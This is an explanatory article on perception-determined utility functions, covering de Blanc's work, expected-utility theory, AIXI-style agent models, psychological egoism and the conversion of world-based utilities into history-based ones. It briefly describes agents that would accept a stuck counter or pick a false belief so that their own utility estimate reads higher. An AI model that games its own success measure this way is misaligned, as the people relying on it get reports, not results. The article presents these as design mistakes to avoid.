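# Perception-Determined Utility Functions

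## Agents, percepts and the definition

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome that an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program. A utility function is perception-determined when this number depends only on the signals that reach the agent from the world. If two courses of events would look, sound and feel the same to the agent throughout its existence, a perception-determined utility function gives them the same value, however much they differ in places the agent never perceives.

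Peter de Blanc, of the mathematics department at Temple University, wrote about perception-determined utility functions in a forum post and a paper, both from 2009. In the post, *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, published on LessWrong, he argued against the view that people can only have utility functions of this kind. In the paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, he assumed such a function to prove a theorem about very general artificial agents, and remarked that this was perhaps the paper's "most philosophically questionable assumption". Both draw on decision theory, the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together. The paper adds a mathematical model of an agent that exchanges signals with its surroundings, which is needed to define a perception-determined utility function exactly.

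### Expected utility and the choice of outcomes

An agent is seldom certain what its acts will lead to, so decision theorists rank acts by expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella she stays dry but encumbered in any weather, which has utility 5. Without it she gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and walks dry and free if it does not (utility 10). Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so she should take it.

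If the utilities are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free, the three outcomes keep their order. But leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it scores 4, so the advice changes to leaving it. The gaps between utilities matter as well as their order, and a theory of utility has to explain where the gaps come from.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard explanation in 1944. They looked at preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. In the example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok therefore lies three quarters of the way up her scale: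 if Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem extends this to any finite set of outcomes, provided the agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
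- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the order.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

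The conditions constrain how preferences over lotteries relate to one another, but they do not restrict what the outcomes can be. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* lists money, goods and events as possible outcomes and adds that outcomes could be anything. A parent who would rather die than let her child die can satisfy all four conditions, and so can a miser or a stamp collector.

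Outcomes must be specific in every way that matters to their value, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes about Leonard Savage's later version of expected utility theory. If lemonade is better on hot days than on cold ones, "I drink lemonade" is too coarse an outcome and has to be split by the weather. The same applies to perceptions, such as the outcome "I receive a letter which says that my brother is well". A woman who cares how her brother is must split this outcome in two, because the letter may be true or false, while a woman who cares only about receiving such letters can leave it whole. Both can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. They differ in how they list the outcomes before those conditions apply, and a perception-determined utility function is one way to draw up that list.

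### Actions, percepts and environments

De Blanc used a model from the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which studies idealised agents that could cope with any environment. Time runs in discrete steps, or cycles. In cycle $n$ the agent outputs an action $y_n$ from a set $Y$ of possible actions, and its environment sends back a percept $x_n$ from a set $X$ of possible percepts (de Blanc calls them "perceptions"). A percept is everything the agent receives from its environment in that cycle. For a robot, this might be one camera frame together with the readings of its other sensors. Many writers divide a percept in two. In Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it consists of an observation and a reward, which is a number whose total the agent tries to maximise.

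The actions and percepts, in order, form the history $y_1 x_1 y_2 x_2 \ldots$ A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history so far. For example, a robot's policy might be to turn left whenever the last camera frame was dark. But a policy may use the whole past, and in general it has to. Leike notes that no shorter summary of the past is enough for every environment, because an environment may react to something the agent did a million steps ago.

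The environment is whatever produces percepts in response to actions. De Blanc wrote it as a function $Q$ from strings of actions to percepts, so that $x_n = Q(y_1, \ldots, y_n)$. The percept in each cycle depends on all the actions up to that point and no later ones. Environments can also involve chance. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), an environment gives a probability for each string of percepts, given the agent's actions.

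An environment usually contains far more than the agent receives from it. The definition in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a set of possible states of the environment, which are in general hidden from the agent. For example, a security camera in a hallway delivers only pictures of the hallway, while the state of its environment includes what is happening in every room of the building.

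The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior, an assignment of probabilities to candidate environments before any percepts arrive. De Blanc required the prior to give every computable environment, meaning one that a computer program could simulate, a probability above zero. To construct such a prior, he numbered all the programs in some programming language 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gave program $i$ the weight $2^{-i}$. He then discarded the programs that fail to return a percept for some string of actions, and divided the remaining weights by their total so that they sum to one. An environment's probability is the sum of the weights of all the programs that compute it.

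In a universal prior, shorter programs get higher probability. The usual choice, which Wyeth and Hutter follow, gives an environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth ($2^{-10}$) of the other's weight. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, maximises expected reward under a prior of this kind.

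The expected utility of a policy now follows in the same way as that of taking an umbrella. For each candidate environment, work out what would happen if the agent followed the policy there, take the utility of that, and weight it by the environment's probability. If $p$ is the policy, $q$ runs over the candidate environments, and $x^{p,q}$ stands for all the percepts the agent would ever receive by following $p$ in $q$, the sum is

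$$EU(p) = \sum_q P(q)\, U(x^{p,q}).$$

Suppose a machine has one button and can see one lamp. In environment 1, which has probability 0.8, pressing the button in the first cycle turns the lamp green permanently. In environment 2, which has probability 0.2, it turns the lamp red permanently. If the machine never presses the button, the lamp stays dark in both environments. Let the utility be 1 for endless green, 0 for endless red and 0.6 for endless dark. Pressing at once has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, while never pressing has 0.6, so the machine should press. If it then sees green, it can rule out environment 2. In general, an agent rules out the environments that are inconsistent with its percepts so far and computes the average utility over the rest.

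### The definition

The formula above contains a decision that is easy to pass over. The utility function $U$ takes as its input the sequence of percepts and nothing else. In de Blanc's notation,

$$U : X^{\mathbb{N}} \to \mathbb{R},$$

where $X^{\mathbb{N}}$ is the set of all infinite sequences of percepts and $\mathbb{R}$ the real numbers. This is the exact definition of a perception-determined utility function. The sequence covers the agent's entire existence: when an agent that has already received $n$ percepts looks ahead, de Blanc joins those $n$ to the percepts it expects and applies $U$ to the whole.

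The same idea can take the form of a test on worlds, where a world is a complete course of events, including what the agent does and everything it never finds out. A utility function over worlds is perception-determined if $U(w) = U(w')$ whenever the worlds $w$ and $w'$ yield the same percepts for the agent, cycle by cycle, forever. It is easy to see that the two versions agree. If the value of a world depends only on its percept sequence, then two worlds with the same sequence must have the same value. Conversely, if all worlds with the same sequence have the same value, one can assign that common value to the sequence itself and so obtain a function on $X^{\mathbb{N}}$. (Sequences that occur in no world can get any value one likes.)

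The word "forever" in the test means that later discoveries count. A collector who learns after thirty years that a painting is forged receives different percepts from a collector whose painting is genuine, so a perception-determined function may value the two lives differently. It must value them equally if the forgery never comes to light and never otherwise affects what the collector perceives. The test covers only the percepts an agent receives, not those it could have received. If a drawer holds a letter in one world and is empty in another, and the agent never opens it, the two worlds can still count as the same under the test.

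*The Domain of Your Utility Function* gives pleasure minus pain as an example of a perception-determined utility function, and the number of living humans as an example of one that is not. The first example works at least if pleasure and pain count among the signals that a mind receives. For the second, suppose that a disease kills everyone on a remote island in one world, that the islanders live on in another, and that no trace of the difference ever reaches the agent. The number of living humans differs between these worlds, but the agent's percepts are the same. The number of living humans shown by a population counter on the agent's screen, however, is perception-determined. An agent that maximised this number would be content with a broken counter stuck at a high value. De Blanc drew the same contrast when he compared his assumption to supposing that a person cares about his perception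 of his family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves.

In de Blanc's paper, the restriction comes from the definition of an environment as well as the choice of $U$. Suppose that in environment 1 of the toy case, pressing the button also opens a sluice and floods a village out of the machine's view. The lamp still turns green, so the calculation does not change. De Blanc's notation cannot express the flood, because an environment there is a function from actions to percepts. A program that simulates the lamp and the flooded village computes the same function as one that simulates only the lamp, so the two count as a single hypothesis, with their weights added together. To care about the village, an agent would need both a different utility function and hypotheses that contain more than a list of responses, such as the hidden states in *AIXIjs*.

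### Five inputs for a utility function

Percepts are one of several possible inputs to a utility function, and writers do not always say which input they mean. Five possible inputs come up repeatedly.

| Input | What the function takes | An agent with such a function might want |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | The numbers $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ delivered as part of the percepts | A high total |
| Percepts | The full sequence $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ | To see the sea at least once |
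| Histories | Actions and percepts together | Never to press a certain button |
| Mental states | What the agent believes, remembers and feels | To die without regrets |
| World states | Any fact, perceived or not | Many humans to be alive |

Four of the five classes are nested. A function of rewards is a function of percepts that does not depend on the observation part. A function of percepts is a function of histories that does not depend on the actions. A function of histories is a special case of a function of worlds, because what the agent did and what it received are facts about the world. World-determined functions, the widest class, may depend on unperceived facts but need not, so they include every perception-determined function.

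The reward case is the most familiar, because it is the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical feedback. The utility there is usually a discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma_t r_t$, where the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to a finite number so that an endless stream of bounded rewards still has a finite total. With weights $1/2, 1/4, 1/8$ and so on, a reward of 1 in every cycle comes to a total of 1. Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI by putting other functions of the history in place of this sum, and they note that one may then drop rewards from the percepts altogether. Their utility functions still stop at the history. They are broader than de Blanc's, since they can depend on actions, but a fact that leaves no mark on the agent's actions or percepts cannot enter them. (Some argue that the last step of the chain makes no practical difference,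 since an agent has only its history from which to estimate the state of the world.)

Percepts and histories differ less than the table suggests. If an agent follows a fixed policy that involves no chance, the policy and the percepts together determine every action. The policy gives the first action, the first percept then settles the second, and so on. Two worlds with the same percepts and different actions can therefore arise only under different policies. The difference still matters, because an agent uses its utility function to compare policies. If pressing a button has no perceptible effect, a history-based utility function can give the agent a reason not to press it, but a perception-determined one cannot. The difference disappears if every percept includes a report of the action just taken, as it would for a robot whose camera shows its own arm.

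Mental states do not fit neatly in the chain. Percepts are the agent's inputs, and the agent forms memories and feelings in response to them. The same sounds can reach two people at a concert and move one but bore the other. If a mind worked like a fixed program from a known starting state, and only percepts could affect it, then its history would determine its state at each moment, and a utility function over its mental states would in effect be a history-based one.

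Both of those conditions hold in the standard agent model. *AIXIjs* acknowledges that this model is implicitly dualistic, because the agent is separate from the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. A real agent is part of the world it acts in. A fever or a blow to the head can erase a memory without any signal passing through the senses, so two people could have the same sensory input all their lives and still be in different mental states. A utility function over a real agent's mental states therefore depends on the condition of its brain, which is a fact outside the percept sequence.

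One commenter on de Blanc's post proposed to include mental states by treating an agent's access to its own internal state as a set of internal sensors. Joy, pain and the recollection of last summer would then be part of each percept, along with sights and sounds. De Blanc's own example, pleasure minus pain, needs some such convention to count as perception-determined, and this one seems reasonable. However, it stretches the word "percept" a good deal and covers only what the internal sensors detect, which leaves out a forgotten memory or a mood that the agent does not notice. It also leaves out knowledge in the ordinary sense, since the difference between a person who knows that her brother is well and one who is wrongly convinced of it is whether the brother is in fact well.

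### Perception-determined does not mean selfish

Caring only about one's own percepts is different from caring only about oneself, and an agent can have either property without the other. Suppose an agent wants only to see other people smile, and would give up its comfort, its money and perhaps its health to see it. Its utility function is still perception-determined, because a good enough film of smiling faces would satisfy it as well as a room of happy people. Now suppose a selfish agent wants only to have its own body preserved, whether or not it perceives this. If it falls into a sleep from which it will never wake, it receives the same blank signals whether its body lies safe in a vault or is destroyed by fire in the first year. It still ranks the first outcome above the second, so its utility function is not perception-determined.

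De Blanc's two examples cover the remaining combinations. An agent that maximises its own pleasure minus pain is both selfish and perception-determined, and one that maximises the number of living humans is neither.

There is some truth in the objection that the lover of smiles is selfish because it wants an experience of its own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view, Amartya Sen represents a person by more than one ranking of outcomes. One expresses narrow self-interest. Another widens self-interest to include sympathy, such as the suffering a person feels when watching someone else suffer. A further ranking expresses commitments, which may require her to act against even this wider self-interest. Sympathy in Sen's sense works through what a person perceives and feels, so a perception-determined utility function can include it in full. A commitment to someone's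 welfare need not work that way. Whether sympathy without commitment counts as selfishness is partly a question of how the word is used. The definition of a perception-determined function requires only that its input come from the agent's perceptions, and doesn't specify whose faces, voices or sensations the agent likes.

In the comments under de Blanc's post, one reader argued that altruism and egoism are ultimately the same thing, since anyone can redescribe a selfish act as a selfless one and the reverse, and concluded that de Blanc was answering a wrong question. Another replied that de Blanc's claim was not about selfishness, but that people can care about things they will never experience, whatever anyone calls such preferences.

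### The two-pill case

Another commenter on the same post devised a case that distinguishes the different inputs. In it, a person whose best friend is deathly ill must choose between two pills.

If the friend swallows pill A, he recovers. He will also release a pheromone that convinces the chooser for life that he died, and the two will never meet again. If the chooser swallows pill B, the friend dies. The chooser will be convinced for life that the friend fully recovered and moved very far away, and will occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him. Taking both pills is not an option. The commenter expected people to choose A because they desire their friend's health, not the belief that he is healthy.

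What a utility function recommends here depends on its input and on what it assigns high utility to. The simplest assumption in each case is that the function assigns higher utility when the friend is healthier, to the extent that its input reflects the friend's health.

A function of mental states most clearly favors pill B, which gives the chooser the conviction that the friend is well and the warmth that goes with it, while pill A brings decades of mourning. A function of rewards also favors B if the rewards track how pleasant each moment is. For a function of percepts, the result depends on what counts as a percept. If the hallucinated conversations count, because they reach the chooser's mind in the same way as real ones, then the function favors B, which supplies many signs of a healthy friend while A supplies none. If only signals from the outer senses count, neither pill brings any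 further sign of the friend, and the function gives little basis for choosing between them. A history-based function can do everything that a function of percepts can, and it can also assign value to actions. It might favor A because giving a sick friend the cure is a good thing to do. A world-determined function that assigns value to the friend's survival favors A because he survives.

However, choosing pill A does not quite prove that a person's utility function depends on more than percepts. The percept sequence covers the person's whole life, including the moment when they read the two labels and watch the friend swallow. A perception-determined function could assign a high value to any sequence that contains this scene, whatever the person later believes, and would then recommend A.

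A sharper version of the case compares two outcomes of choosing pill A. In the first, the pill works and the friend lives. In the second, the pill is a dud that releases the pheromone but cures nothing, and the friend dies. In both, the chooser reads the same label, watches the same scene, becomes convinced that the friend is dead and never hears of him again. Every perception-determined utility function must therefore assign the two outcomes the same utility. So must every history-based one, since the chooser's actions are also the same. A utility function that gives weight to the friend's survival assigns the first outcome a higher utility.

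## The argument that an agent can only value its own perceptions

Someone might reply that nobody can really prefer the working pill to the dud, because people can only compare outcomes by what they expect to experience. *The Domain of Your Utility Function* sets out an argument for this view in three steps:

1. The outside world affects your decisions only through your state of mind, which "screens off" the world from them.
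2. Therefore, the input to your utility function is a state of your mind and not a state of the world.
3. Therefore, when you choose between outcomes, you can judge only between the experiences you anticipate, and not between external consequences.

If the argument worked, every utility function would have to be perception-determined, at least if "percept" is broad enough to include a person's feelings. De Blanc accepted that people do their calculations inside their own minds but denied that the conclusion follows.

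### Screening off

Screening off is a relation between three variables. C screens off A from B if, once you know C, learning A tells you nothing more about B. Take a thermostat that turns a heater on whenever it reads less than 18 degrees. Cold rooms tend to have their heaters on, so the temperature of the room and the state of the heater are correlated. But if you already know that the thermostat reads 22, you know that the heater is off, even if the room is at 14 degrees and the sun happens to be shining on the thermostat. In symbols,

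$$P(\text{heater on} \mid \text{reading, room temperature}) = P(\text{heater on} \mid \text{reading}).$$

Similarly, the world affects a person's decisions only through her mind. A woman who believes her house is on fire will run out just as fast if the alarm is false, and she will stay in her armchair during a real fire that she hasn't noticed. Given the complete state of her mind when she decides, facts about the house don't help predict her decision, though they still affect whether she succeeds, since the door may be locked. The first step of the argument is therefore very plausible.

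The second step does not follow from it. Let $M$ be the state of the woman's mind when she decides, and let $P_M(w \mid a)$ be the probability that she gives, in that state, to the world turning out as $w$ if she takes action $a$. An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_w P_M(w \mid a)\, U(w).$$

Her mind supplies everything in this sum: the worlds she considers, their probabilities and the rule $U$ by which she scores them. The outside world can change her decision only by changing $M$, but this is true whatever $U$ is. $U(w)$ could be the pleasure she feels in $w$, the number of people alive in $w$, or the number of trees on an island she will never visit. Screening off holds in all three cases, so it gives no reason to favor pleasure.

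### The present mind and the futures it imagines

De Blanc replied with two diagrams. Each shows a person's mind as a large box in which the person calculates the expected utility of a plan. The box contains several possible futures, and each future contains a small box for the person's mind in that future, with a label such as "Extrapolated Mind A". In the first diagram, arrows run from the small boxes to the utilities. The person works out what would happen to them in each future, subtracts the pain from the pleasure, and averages the results, weighted by probability. In the second diagram, the arrows start from the futures as a whole, so any property of a future can count, such as how many people it contains or how many of them have ice cream cones. The diagrams look so similar that one reader thought they were identical, and another had to point out that the arrows start in different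 places.

De Blanc says the argument rests on confusing the mind that calculates utility with the future minds it imagines. The inputs to the calculation do exist inside the mind that performs it, but they need not come from the imagined minds.

Suppose you can spend some money either on sending an ice cream van to a distant town that you will never hear from again, or on cones for yourself and three friends. There is a 50% chance that the van breaks down on the way; otherwise, 100 people get a cone. If utility is the number of people with ice cream, sending the van has an expected utility of 50 and buying the cones has a utility of 4. If utility is your own pleasure minus pain, the van might score 0 and the cones 3. You can calculate both utilities at once from the same information, and both utility functions rank lotteries in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

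The argument would also imply that people can't value their own future experiences, which are outside their present minds just as the ice cream is. Next year's pleasure, like the ice cream, can influence today's decision only through today's expectation of it. People could then value only their state of mind at the moment of choice, which their choice would come too late to affect.

JGWeissman (2010), in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, shows how a programmer could make the same mistake. The programmer has a utility function over states of the universe and gives the agent a procedure that computes it from the agent's current knowledge. The agent then looks for the action after which it expects this procedure to return the highest number. JGWeissman asks what happens when one option is to acquire a false belief. Suppose this option would lead to a state worth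 10 but make the agent believe the state was worth 100, while a second option would lead to a state worth 50 that the agent would value correctly. The agent chooses the false belief because it expects to compute 100 afterwards. If it instead applied the utility function to the futures it now foresees, it would compare 10 with 50 and choose the second option. So an agent can pursue its own future impressions even though its utility function is about the universe.

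### Access to sense data

The commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* who proposed counting internal sensors among an agent's senses gave a different argument for the conclusion de Blanc disputes, starting from what an agent can know. The commenter reasoned that, with those sensors included, an adult agent has only sense data and its genetic heritage to go on, and concluded that utility functions can accept only sense data as inputs.

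Much of this argument is right. An agent can't observe the state of the world directly and has to estimate it from signals. Two agents with the same design, prior and signals will act alike even if one lives among real people and the other among convincing imitations. A woman who cares whether her brother is well can act on that concern only by relying on letters, phone calls and other evidence of how he is.

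An agent whose only evidence is her perceptions can still care about something other than those perceptions. Consider a doctor who treats a patient for anaemia remotely and learns about the patient only from laboratory reports. She can prescribe a drug that restores the patient's red blood cells, or one that leaves the blood unchanged but interferes with the laboratory's test so that every later report comes back normal. She knows this from a journal article, and she prescribes the first drug. All her evidence came through her senses, including what she read in the article, but she chose by comparing two conditions of the patient's blood.

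Her choice is possible because evidence available before a decision can distinguish outcomes that no later evidence will. She learns from the article how likely each drug is to cure the patient. Her utility function separately determines how much a cure matters, and it can depend on the state of the blood. The access argument uses "input" for both the evidence that sets the probabilities and the thing that has value. It is correct that an agent's evidence is limited to its inputs, but it gives no reason to think that what the agent values is limited in the same way.

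The commenter added that an agent would have to reconstruct the state of the world from its perceptions before it could apply a world-determined function, so the world-determined functions it can calculate are a subset of the perception-determined ones. Even if this claim about rewriting one function as another is correct, the doctor still has her reason to prescribe the first drug.

### Anticipated satisfaction and present pleasure

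People who say they would die to save others seem to be a counterexample to the third step. De Blanc reports the reply that such a person expects enough satisfaction in the moments before death to outweigh the rest of their life.

De Blanc found this psychologically unrealistic, and some rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose someone gives up forty years of life, with sixteen waking hours a day and one unit of net pleasure an hour. To make up for the lost 233,600 units in the last ten seconds, the person would need pleasure about 84 million times as intense as usual. De Blanc suspected that brains count joy and pain in something like unary, the system of tally marks, and so cannot count very high. Writing 84 million takes eight digits in decimal notation but 84 million strokes in tally marks. He admitted that he had no good reference for this guess about the brain.

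Another commenter offered an explanation that requires less extreme feelings. The rescuer may expect years of survivor's guilt if he lets the others die, and this pain could outweigh the pleasures of staying alive. We can test explanations of this kind by removing the guilt. A further commenter asked whether you would kill someone for $100 if you could then be made to forget it and would never find out, and expected a "yes" from people with perception-determined utility functions and a "no" from everyone else. Others in the thread thought very few people would accept at that price, though one guessed that many acquaintances would for $100,000. The test is suggestive but not decisive, because the killing itself is an experience, and a perception-determined function could give it a large negative value.

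Another defence moves the pleasure from the future to the present. You say that you would die for others because it pleases you *now* to think of yourself as that sort of person. If the time came, you would do it because destroying this picture of yourself would seem worse than dying. This defence doesn't require you to feel a lifetime's worth of pleasure in ten seconds, and it may well be true of some people.

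However, present pleasure doesn't support the three-step argument, because being motivated by it is compatible with any utility function. Imagine a mind that finds the thought of a future more pleasant the more living humans that future contains, and that always chooses the future it finds most pleasant to think about. It would act exactly like an agent that maximises the number of living humans, even when it would never perceive the humans it saved. Pleasant thoughts always move this mind to act, but its choices depend on what those thoughts are about.

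### Psychological egoism and Butler's stone

The idea that people sacrifice themselves for the satisfaction they anticipate is much older than the literature on utility functions. It belongs to psychological egoism, which Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism* (1978) describes as the doctrine that people can desire only their own self-interest as an end in itself. In the most common version, which Feinberg attributes to Jeremy Bentham, that end is one's own pleasure. An agent with only this end has the utility function that de Blanc gives as an example, pleasure minus pain.

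One argument for egoism starts from the fact that all my motives are my own and concludes that I always seek something for myself. Feinberg replies that the first claim is a tautology, so nothing about the aim of a motive can follow from it. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, makes the same point by distinguishing the subject of a desire, who has it, from its object, which is what the desire is for, so I can have a desire that isn't about me. De Blanc's reply that a calculation can take place in my mind without being about my mind has the same structure.

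Another argument is that people usually feel pleasure when they get what they want, so pleasure must be what they wanted. Feinberg replies, borrowing from William James, that an ocean liner burns coal throughout its voyage, but burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. He also discusses a story in which Abraham Lincoln stops a coach to rescue some piglets from the mud, then calls the rescue the essence of selfishness because he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day. Feinberg asks why the rescue would bring Lincoln any peace of mind if he didn't already care about the piglets.

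Part of the appeal of egoism comes from an ambiguity in the word "satisfaction". Feinberg and Moran distinguish the satisfaction of a desire, which just means that the desired thing comes about, from the satisfaction of a person, which is a feeling. Someone who becomes famous and finds fame empty has satisfied a desire without feeling satisfied. If a soldier dies so that his friends can escape, and they escape an hour later, his desire is satisfied when he can no longer feel anything. He trivially wanted his desire satisfied in the first sense, but we can't infer from this whether he expected a feeling.

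Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop, gave the classic version of Feinberg's point about the pigs in a sermon published in 1726. Butler argues that our appetites are for external things, not for the pleasure they bring. Without such an appetite, he says, there could be no enjoyment "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone" (Project Canterbury text). Pleasure requires that a thing fit a prior desire for it, so we must sometimes desire things other than pleasure.

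This doesn't quite refute the view that pleasure is our only ultimate end, though many philosophers have thought it does. Sober (1992) objects that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, explains how both could be true. A person expects something to bring pleasure, desires it for that reason, gets it, and then feels pleasure because the desire has been fulfilled. The pleasure comes after the desire, as Butler says, but the *expectation* of pleasure comes before the desire and explains it.

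The Scottish jurist Lord Kames tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that if a good deed will gratify me only if I want to do it, then I have no prospect of gratification until I want to do it, so the prospect cannot produce the desire. Tilley answers that I might expect pleasure from something I don't yet want because a person I trust has told me about it, or because it resembles things that have pleased me before. For example, a friend's enthusiasm could convince me that I would enjoy gardening before I wanted to garden.

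Lincoln's case is therefore less conclusive than Feinberg suggests. His distress at leaving the pigs may well have come from concern for them. But an egoist could say that the sow's squealing upset him as a loud alarm might, and that he wanted the pigs out of the mud only so that he would stop feeling upset. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson have explained why this sort of dispute is hard to settle by experiment. Researchers can fairly easily test whether people help for an external reward such as money, but it is much harder to rule out internal rewards, such as a warm feeling or relief from guilt, which egoists can always appeal to.

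Tilley thinks that what remains of Butler's argument still blocks the inference from "we usually get pleasure when our desires are fulfilled" to "we ultimately desire only pleasure". If some of that pleasure occurs *because* we got what we wanted, we can explain it without supposing that we wanted the thing for the sake of pleasure. Similarly, if someone who died for others felt satisfaction at the end, that would be no evidence that they did it for the satisfaction, since we would expect people who care about others for those others' sake to feel it too.

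Satisfaction also cannot be the whole content of a utility function. Feinberg points out that if people desire only the satisfaction of their desires, we must ask what those desires are for, and answering "satisfaction" starts an endless regress. Pleasant sensations such as warmth or sweetness avoid the regress because they can be described without mentioning a desire. But Feinberg finds it incredible that the Christian martyrs who faced the lions were seeking pleasant sensations.

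### Refuting an argument and refuting a domain

A function's domain is the set of inputs it can take. One commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* objected that de Blanc had refuted nothing, because the view he attacked only specifies a domain, and it is hard to see how anyone could refute a domain. The commenter gave the example of an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it perceives in its field of vision. This agent has no interest in the rest of the universe, and its utility function is coherent.

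The example is sound, and de Blanc's reply is consistent with it. He showed that an agent *can* have a utility function over the world, not that every agent does or should. Another commenter summarized the post as saying that we can only evaluate things using our minds, but this does not mean that we can only care about states of our minds. Someone designing an agent, or a mathematical model of one, can still define its utility function over percepts.

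A utility function meant to describe an agent that already has preferences must fit those preferences. If a woman prefers that her brother be well even if she would never perceive any difference, then a function of her percepts misdescribes her, however coherent it is. She might not have that preference, and the only way to find out is to look at what she values.

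## Converting a utility over worlds into one over histories

An agent can replace a utility function over worlds with one over its own evidence without changing any of its choices, provided the evidence includes its actions as well as its perceptions. The commenter who argued that an agent has only sense data to go on was therefore nearly right to claim that any world-determined utility function the agent can calculate is already a function of its perceptions.

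### The conversion

Suppose an agent has a utility function $U$ over worlds and reaches the end of its life with a complete history $h$, which lists all its actions and percepts. It still doesn't know exactly which world it lived in, but it can work out how probable each world is given $h$ and take the average utility:

$$u(h) = E[U \mid h] = \sum_w P(w \mid h)\, U(w).$$

Here $P(w \mid h)$ is the agent's posterior, the probability it assigns to the world $w$ given all of $h$.

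The forum post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result. Suppose $U$ counts the lives she saves, and her donation has a one in four chance of saving a life. Then $u$ is 0.25 for a history in which she donates and hears nothing more, and 0 for one in which she keeps the money. She can compare the two without learning whether her donation saved anyone.

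*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) defines the utility of a history in much this way, as an average over the hidden states that a learned model of the environment might have passed through. Hibbard used only the most probable model, so his version approximates the full average. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) calls the conversion a "type cast", after the programming operation that turns a value of one type into another. Everitt and Hutter take the probabilities from the true environment instead of the agent's prior, to compare what a designer values with what an agent pursues.

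The conversion preserves $U$'s ranking of policies, which are what an agent chooses between, but not its ranking of worlds. When the friend swallows pill A, it either cures him or is a dud, and the chooser becomes convinced in both cases that he died. $U$ is 1 if the friend lives and 0 if he dies. If one pill in ten is a dud, $u$ is 0.9 for the chooser's history in both cases.

### Why every policy keeps its expected utility

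For any single policy, the two expected utilities agree because averaging utility over the worlds compatible with each history, and then over histories weighted by their probability, gives the same result as averaging over all worlds. This leaves open whether a history's average depends on the policy. If it did, an agent comparing two policies would be using a different utility function over histories for each. The proof therefore has to show that one function $u$ works for all policies.

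Split each world into the history $h$ and everything else, $s$, which includes all the facts the agent never perceives. Let the agent live for $T$ cycles and follow a policy $\pi$, which may involve chance. Write $\pi(y_t \mid h_{<t})$ for the probability that the policy outputs action $y_t$ after the history up to that point. The probability of ending up with both $s$ and $h$ is then

$$P_\pi(s,h) = \left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid h_{<t})\right] Q(s, x \,\|\, y).$$

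The factor $Q(s, x \,\|\, y)$ is the probability of the hidden facts $s$ and the percepts $x$ if the agent outputs the actions $y$, averaged over all candidate environments using their prior weights. The double bar, which Wyeth and Hutter also use, means that $Q$ treats the actions as inputs to the environment and does not assign them probabilities.

Call the product in brackets $\pi(h)$. It doesn't contain $s$, because the agent picks its actions on the basis of its history and cannot see the hidden facts. By Bayes' rule,

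$$P_\pi(s \mid h) = \frac{\pi(h)\, Q(s, x \,\|\, y)}{\sum_{s'} \pi(h)\, Q(s', x \,\|\, y)} = \frac{Q(s, x \,\|\, y)}{\sum_{s'} Q(s', x \,\|\, y)}.$$

The policy cancels. (A history with $\pi(h) = 0$ never occurs under $\pi$, so it makes no difference to the sum below.) Since the posterior is the same for every policy, so is $u$, and therefore

$$E_\pi[U] = \sum_h P_\pi(h) \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, U(s,h) = \sum_h P_\pi(h)\, u(h) = E_\pi[u].$$

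If the agent lives forever, integrals replace the sums, and the expectation of $U$ must exist under every policy, which is not guaranteed when $U$ is unbounded.

The cancellation occurs because an agent looking back on its own actions already has, in $h$, the evidence that led it to choose them. The actions may have changed the world, and $Q$ takes account of this, but the agent's reasons for choosing them give it no new evidence. Similarly, suppose you see a neighbour leave the house with an umbrella. You can infer something about the weather if you know that he follows the forecast, but not if you know that he carries an umbrella every day. If you have read the same forecast as he has, his habits no longer matter, because you can't learn more from the umbrella than you did from the forecast.

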